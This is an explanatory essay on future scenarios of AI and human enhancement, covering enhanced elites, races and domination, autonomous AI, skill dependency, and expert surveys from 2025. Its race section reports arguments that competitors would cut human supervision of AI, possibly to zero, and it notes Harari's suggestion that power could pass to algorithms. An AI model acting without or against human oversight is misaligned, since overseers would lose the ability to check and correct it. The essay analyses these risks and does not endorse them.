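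The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes this outcome in Nation's *Is inequality about to get worse?*. He points out that nobles used to claim to be superior to everyone else, but an enhanced class really would be more intelligent, healthier and longer-lived. Others might therefore find it sensible to hand over power. Harari thinks that governments educated and vaccinated ordinary people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they needed soldiers and factory workers, and that automation removes this reason. In an essay that Madan reposted, Harari asks whether the elites of countries such as Brazil and India would rather help hundreds of millions of poor people or upgrade a few million rich ones.

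A high price alone wouldn't stop most people from getting an enhancement. If an implant cost $100,000 and raised its owner's earnings by $10,000 a year for 30 years, a bank could lend a poor worker the money. At 5 per cent interest, the repayments would be about $6,500 a year, leaving the worker about $3,500 a year better off. Access would stay narrow only if there were another obstacle. Banks might refuse the loans because they couldn't repossess an implant, or parents might have to choose the enhancement before a child was born. Existing owners might also lobby for limits on supply if much of the benefit came from being ahead of other people.

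The technology would also have to improve slowly; otherwise, a newcomer with a later implant could soon overtake a family that bought an early one.

*Cognitive Debt* describes a similar division, which it calls cognitive stratification, that doesn't depend on surgery. It draws on work by Sharp and colleagues about unequal access to AI agents. People differ in whether they have agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. If a customer's agent negotiates a loan with a bank's agent, the side with the better agent may get better terms. This case lies between the table's broad and narrow rows, because everyone might have an agent but only a few people might have a good one.

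Differences in how many AI agents people and companies can run seem more likely to last than differences in how good those agents are. Freely available models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so a customer's agent could soon be as good as the one their bank uses today. But a customer who can afford only one agent has no similar way to catch up with a bank that runs ten thousand.

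One early sign of an entrenched class would be regulators approving enhancements for healthy buyers while public health services refused to pay for them. Another would be professional examinations that people couldn't realistically pass without an enhancement. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) quotes an essay by the technology analyst Ray Wang, who expects societies to argue about what "baseline human capability" is once augmented people compete with "natural" ones.

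The main reason for doubt is that the unenhanced majority would still have votes. Harari's account of why governments help ordinary people is too narrow, because rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work in a factory or fight in a war. Our World in Data also describes universal literacy in Europe as an ambition that came from the Enlightenment, so ideas had some influence alongside the needs of armies and employers. A majority that could see a class forming would have strong reason to demand subsidies. The class could survive only by ignoring or weakening that majority, which is much easier in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

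### Fast, narrow and contested: a race between states or firms

A race could begin when one company or government gained a tool that made its researchers much more effective. Its rivals would fear falling behind, put more money into their own versions and save time wherever they could. They would also stop sharing their best work, so access would narrow even though several groups had almost the same capability. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, imagines each country saying that it doesn't want to do something dangerous but can't trust its rivals not to. He concludes that humanity would lose such a race, whoever won it.

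A company with a short lead can lose it by testing carefully. A company with the typical seven-week lead that spent ten weeks on safety tests would finish three weeks behind a rival that did none. A rule requiring both companies to test for ten weeks would delay them equally and keep the leader ahead, as long as each could check that the other obeyed.

Racers might also save time by supervising their AI less. The researcher Steve Byrnes argues in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* that people who let AI systems make fast decisions for reasons nobody understands will have an advantage over people who insist on checking, so the usual level of supervision could fall to zero.

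A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that checking doesn't have to be slow, because a person could approve only the important steps of a large plan. If an AI needs a month to carry out the plan and a person needs a day to review it, the review adds only about 3 per cent to the total time. But if the AI later needs only an hour, the review takes up almost all the time. Another commenter pointed out that a thirtyfold speed-up in research would require AI to do at least 97 per cent of the work, which follows from Amdahl's law. Competitors in a race would see the remaining human work as an obvious thing to cut.

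A race continues only if a lead is valuable but not decisive, and the racers can see enough of each other's progress to worry. Early signs of such a race would include shorter safety tests, longer delays before the public gets a model, and governments that treat ordinary AI research as secret.

A race also depends on the belief that second place is worth much less than first, and that belief could easily be wrong. A company seven weeks behind the leader still has customers, and a country seven months behind can still treat its patients and defend its borders. If governments and companies accepted this, they would have little reason to cut corners. They may still race out of fear, because they can't be sure that a rival's next advance will be as easy to copy as the last.

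### Fast, narrow and stable: domination by a few

A race would end in domination if one side got far enough ahead to stop the others from catching up. It might buy most of the available chips, hire its rivals' best researchers, obtain laws that kept out competitors, or threaten force. Other countries and companies would then have to accept its terms.

Harari describes how this could happen without an invasion. He imagines someone in San Francisco or Beijing who knows the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in another country. That country would keep its flag and elections, but its officials could be blackmailed. Harari doubts it would still be independent and calls it a data colony. He compares the danger to the nineteenth century, when a few countries such as Britain and Japan industrialized first and then conquered much of the world.

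The leader would have to improve faster than others could copy it and use its advantage before the lead closed. It would also have to rely little on people who might refuse to cooperate. Dictators have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, and have sometimes fallen when those people stopped obeying. Making a thousand rulers more intelligent wouldn't remove that need, but an AI that could do the work of the soldiers and clerks would. This outcome therefore depends more on autonomous AI than on enhancement.

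The clearest warning would be a developer that stopped selling access to its best model. Companies sell access because subscriptions are profitable, but if a model became so capable that its owner could make more by using it privately to invent products or trade shares, the owner would have a reason to keep it. Another warning would be a lag of years instead of months between the best private and public models.

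The best reason to doubt that a few will dominate is that rivals have caught up with leaders within months. In the nineteenth century, the first industrial countries conquered a great deal of territory, but Germany and the United States had both passed Britain in industrial output before the First World War, and no country ended up ruling all the others. To dominate, a few would need a much bigger lead than Britain had, or would have to use a similar lead more ruthlessly.

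### When autonomous AI overtakes enhanced people

The differences between people that the table is based on might matter much less if AI working alone became better than any person, enhanced or not. Byrnes discusses four hopes for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Some people want AI helpers that do what people ask, some expect autonomous AIs that act on their own judgment, some want to supercharge human brains, and some want no transformative AI to be built at all. The table covers helpers and supercharged brains, but not autonomous AI.

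Like Shulman, Byrnes doesn't expect enhanced brains to keep up with AI. He notes that even a digital copy of a human brain, if anyone could make one, might run a hundred times faster than the original.

Economists often argue that comparative advantage would keep people employed even if AI were better at everything, because it would make economic sense to use AI where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. Byrnes disagrees, comparing people in that economy to a moody seven-year-old in a high-tech factory. The owner wouldn't hire the child even for a very low wage, and might pay to keep the child out, because the trouble would cost more than the work was worth.

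A commenter objected that seven-year-olds did useful farm work in the eighteenth century, and that child-labor laws are the main reason they don't work now. Byrnes replied that modern workplaces are less forgiving, so a child might be useful in a small candy shop but not in a modern jelly-bean factory. The disagreement is about whether a worker contributes more than it costs to supervise them and fix their mistakes.

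The same subtraction shows why enhancement might stop helping people get jobs. If an ordinary person's work is worth $5 an hour, an enhanced person's is worth $15, and each requires $20 of checking and correction, an employer loses money by hiring either of them. How well they lived would then depend on what they owned, what the law guaranteed them, and whether the AI systems respected either. People could still compete with each other for enjoyment, as chess players do even though computers can beat them all.

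In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher considers two responses to this kind of obsolescence, by which he means no longer being useful, not dying out. One is a "cyborg utopia", in which people integrate themselves with technology to stay relevant. He finds the idea attractive at first but thinks it has serious practical and ethical risks. Michael Pitts's review of the book explains the objections in more detail. If people stayed useful to employers, the indignities of work would probably continue. People would also become more dependent on machines, and the necessary technology is too distant to improve anyone's life soon.

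Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which machines do most of the work and people pursue games, friendships and achievements with lower stakes than survival or power. Some of this might happen in computer simulations, but it wouldn't have to. He thinks people could each choose a different way of life without agreeing on a single ideal.

Pitts objects that the owners of the simulations in Danaher's virtual utopia could exploit the people inside them. This objection is serious because people who had given up competing with machines would have little to bargain with if the owners raised the price or changed the rules. The utopia therefore needs a guaranteed income and some public control over the machines, even though nobody in it would need an enhancement.

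### When performance rises and unaided ability falls

The table also leaves out what happens when people stop using their tools. *Cognitive Debt* describes a future it calls progressive dependency, in which each convenience leaves people a little less able to work without the tools. They don't notice until some event shows that they can't manage alone and can't easily recover. The paper says this will happen unless people deliberately prevent it.

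It supports that claim partly with a METR trial in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with early-2025 AI tools but thought they had been 20 per cent faster. The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps, but it didn't test whether the developers had lost any skill, and the tools are now old.

The paper also cites research finding that people who had used GPS more over their lives had somewhat worse spatial memory, and a follow-up found that their memory declined faster. The correlation was about −0.2, so differences in GPS use could account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in memory. If AI had a similar effect on reasoning, the loss would be worth preventing but far from a collapse.

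The paper's best argument is about beginners, who may never become experts if AI does the simple tasks they used to learn from. American employment of computer programmers has fallen by 27.5 per cent since 2023, according to official figures the paper cites. Employment can fall for many reasons, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed. But an industry that hires fewer beginners will have fewer experts later, whatever the cause.

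Dependency could occur in any of the eight combinations, and it could move a society from one combination to another. If a supplier's customers can no longer work without its product and would need months of retraining to switch, the supplier's lead becomes more stable, even if it has many rivals and never improves the product. A society that starts with a common tool could end up with a utility that has one owner.

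The most direct early sign would be output that kept rising while scores on tests without AI fell. *Cognitive Debt* reports a prediction from the research firm Gartner that half of organizations would require "AI-free" skills tests by 2026. Such tests would be useful even if employers didn't care about the skills, because without them nobody would know how much skill had been lost. The dangerous losses would be in the skills people need to tell when an AI is wrong. Some other losses would be harmless, as most people's inability to shoe a horse is today.

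### Where the published scenarios fit

The next table gives the combination closest to each scenario and the assumption it depends on most.

| Scenario | Closest combination | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis (*Cognitive Debt*) | Slow, broad, contested | Schools teach basic skills before pupils rely on AI |
| Stratification (*Cognitive Debt*) | Narrow and stable | People with better agents keep their advantage |
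| Progressive dependency (*Cognitive Debt*) | Any | People don't notice their skills fading |
| Upgraded elite (Harari) | Slow, narrow, stable | The rich no longer need other people's work |
| Cyborg utopia (Danaher) | Slow and broad | Merging with machines keeps people useful |
| Virtual utopia (Danaher) | None, because AI does the work | People share in what the machines produce |
| Helper AIs (Byrnes) | Any | People continue to supervise the AI |
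| Autonomous AIs (Byrnes) | None, because AI acts alone | The AI's judgment is good for people |
| Supercharged brains (Byrnes) | Slow and narrow, at least at first | Enhancement arrives before autonomous AI |
| No transformative AI (Byrnes) | Any slow combination | Every capable country and company complies |

The placements are approximate because these writers say little about how long a lead would last. Harari's upgraded elite could also form quickly, and he adds that power might later pass from the elite to the algorithms themselves, an outcome the table does not cover. He told his Davos audience that he was describing possibilities, not making a prophecy.

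Byrnes's categories also overlap. He accepts that no sharp line separates a helper from an autonomous AI, and one commenter expected versions of several visions to coexist. If a single company builds an autonomous AI, the rest of the world can't carry on as before with helpers. Anyone who hopes for only one of these futures has to explain what would stop others from building a different one.

### What experts expected in 2025

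None of these scenarios comes with a probability, but Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reports what experts expect by 2035. Sixty-one per cent expected "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental and revolutionary" change in people as they adapted to AI. Half expected roughly equal amounts of good and bad change, 23 per cent mostly bad and 16 per cent mostly good.

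The survey also covered 12 human abilities and traits, and the table gives the results for seven of them from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Graphic* (2025). Most of the remaining experts expected a balance of good and bad, or little change.

| Ability or trait | More negative change (%) | More positive change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50 | 21 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48 | 16 |
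| Acting independently | 44 | 29 |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36 | 27 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29 | 42 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30 | 40 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30 | 39 |

The experts could consistently expect people to think less deeply but make better decisions if they were imagining decisions made with AI and thinking done without it. They were asked how human capacities would compare with those of people who weren't using advanced AI tools, but the question didn't specify whether the people of 2035 would have their tools with them. The results are therefore compatible with aided performance rising while unaided ability falls, but they can't show that the experts expected this.

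The survey covers speed but not who would have access or how long a lead would last, so it can't be placed in a single row. The 301 experts who answered these questions weren't a random sample, and their opinions may not represent their fields. A July 2025 poll of 1,005 American adults used a probability-based sample. Respondents expected more harm than good on all 12 measures, according to SSRS's *Public views on being human in 2035* (2025). Columbia Gorge News reports that 53 per cent expected mostly negative change in deep thinking, while 14 per cent expected mostly positive change.

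Some experts did write about access when the university repeated the exercise the following winter. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) lists an essay by an anonymous foreign-policy expert who thought "perhaps 10 to 20 percent" of the world's population would be empowered and the rest marginalized. Vanda Scartezini, an IT consultant in Brazil, expected no more than half of users to be able to exploit AI's full potential. Both figures are individual guesses, the first about everyone alive and the second about people who already use AI.
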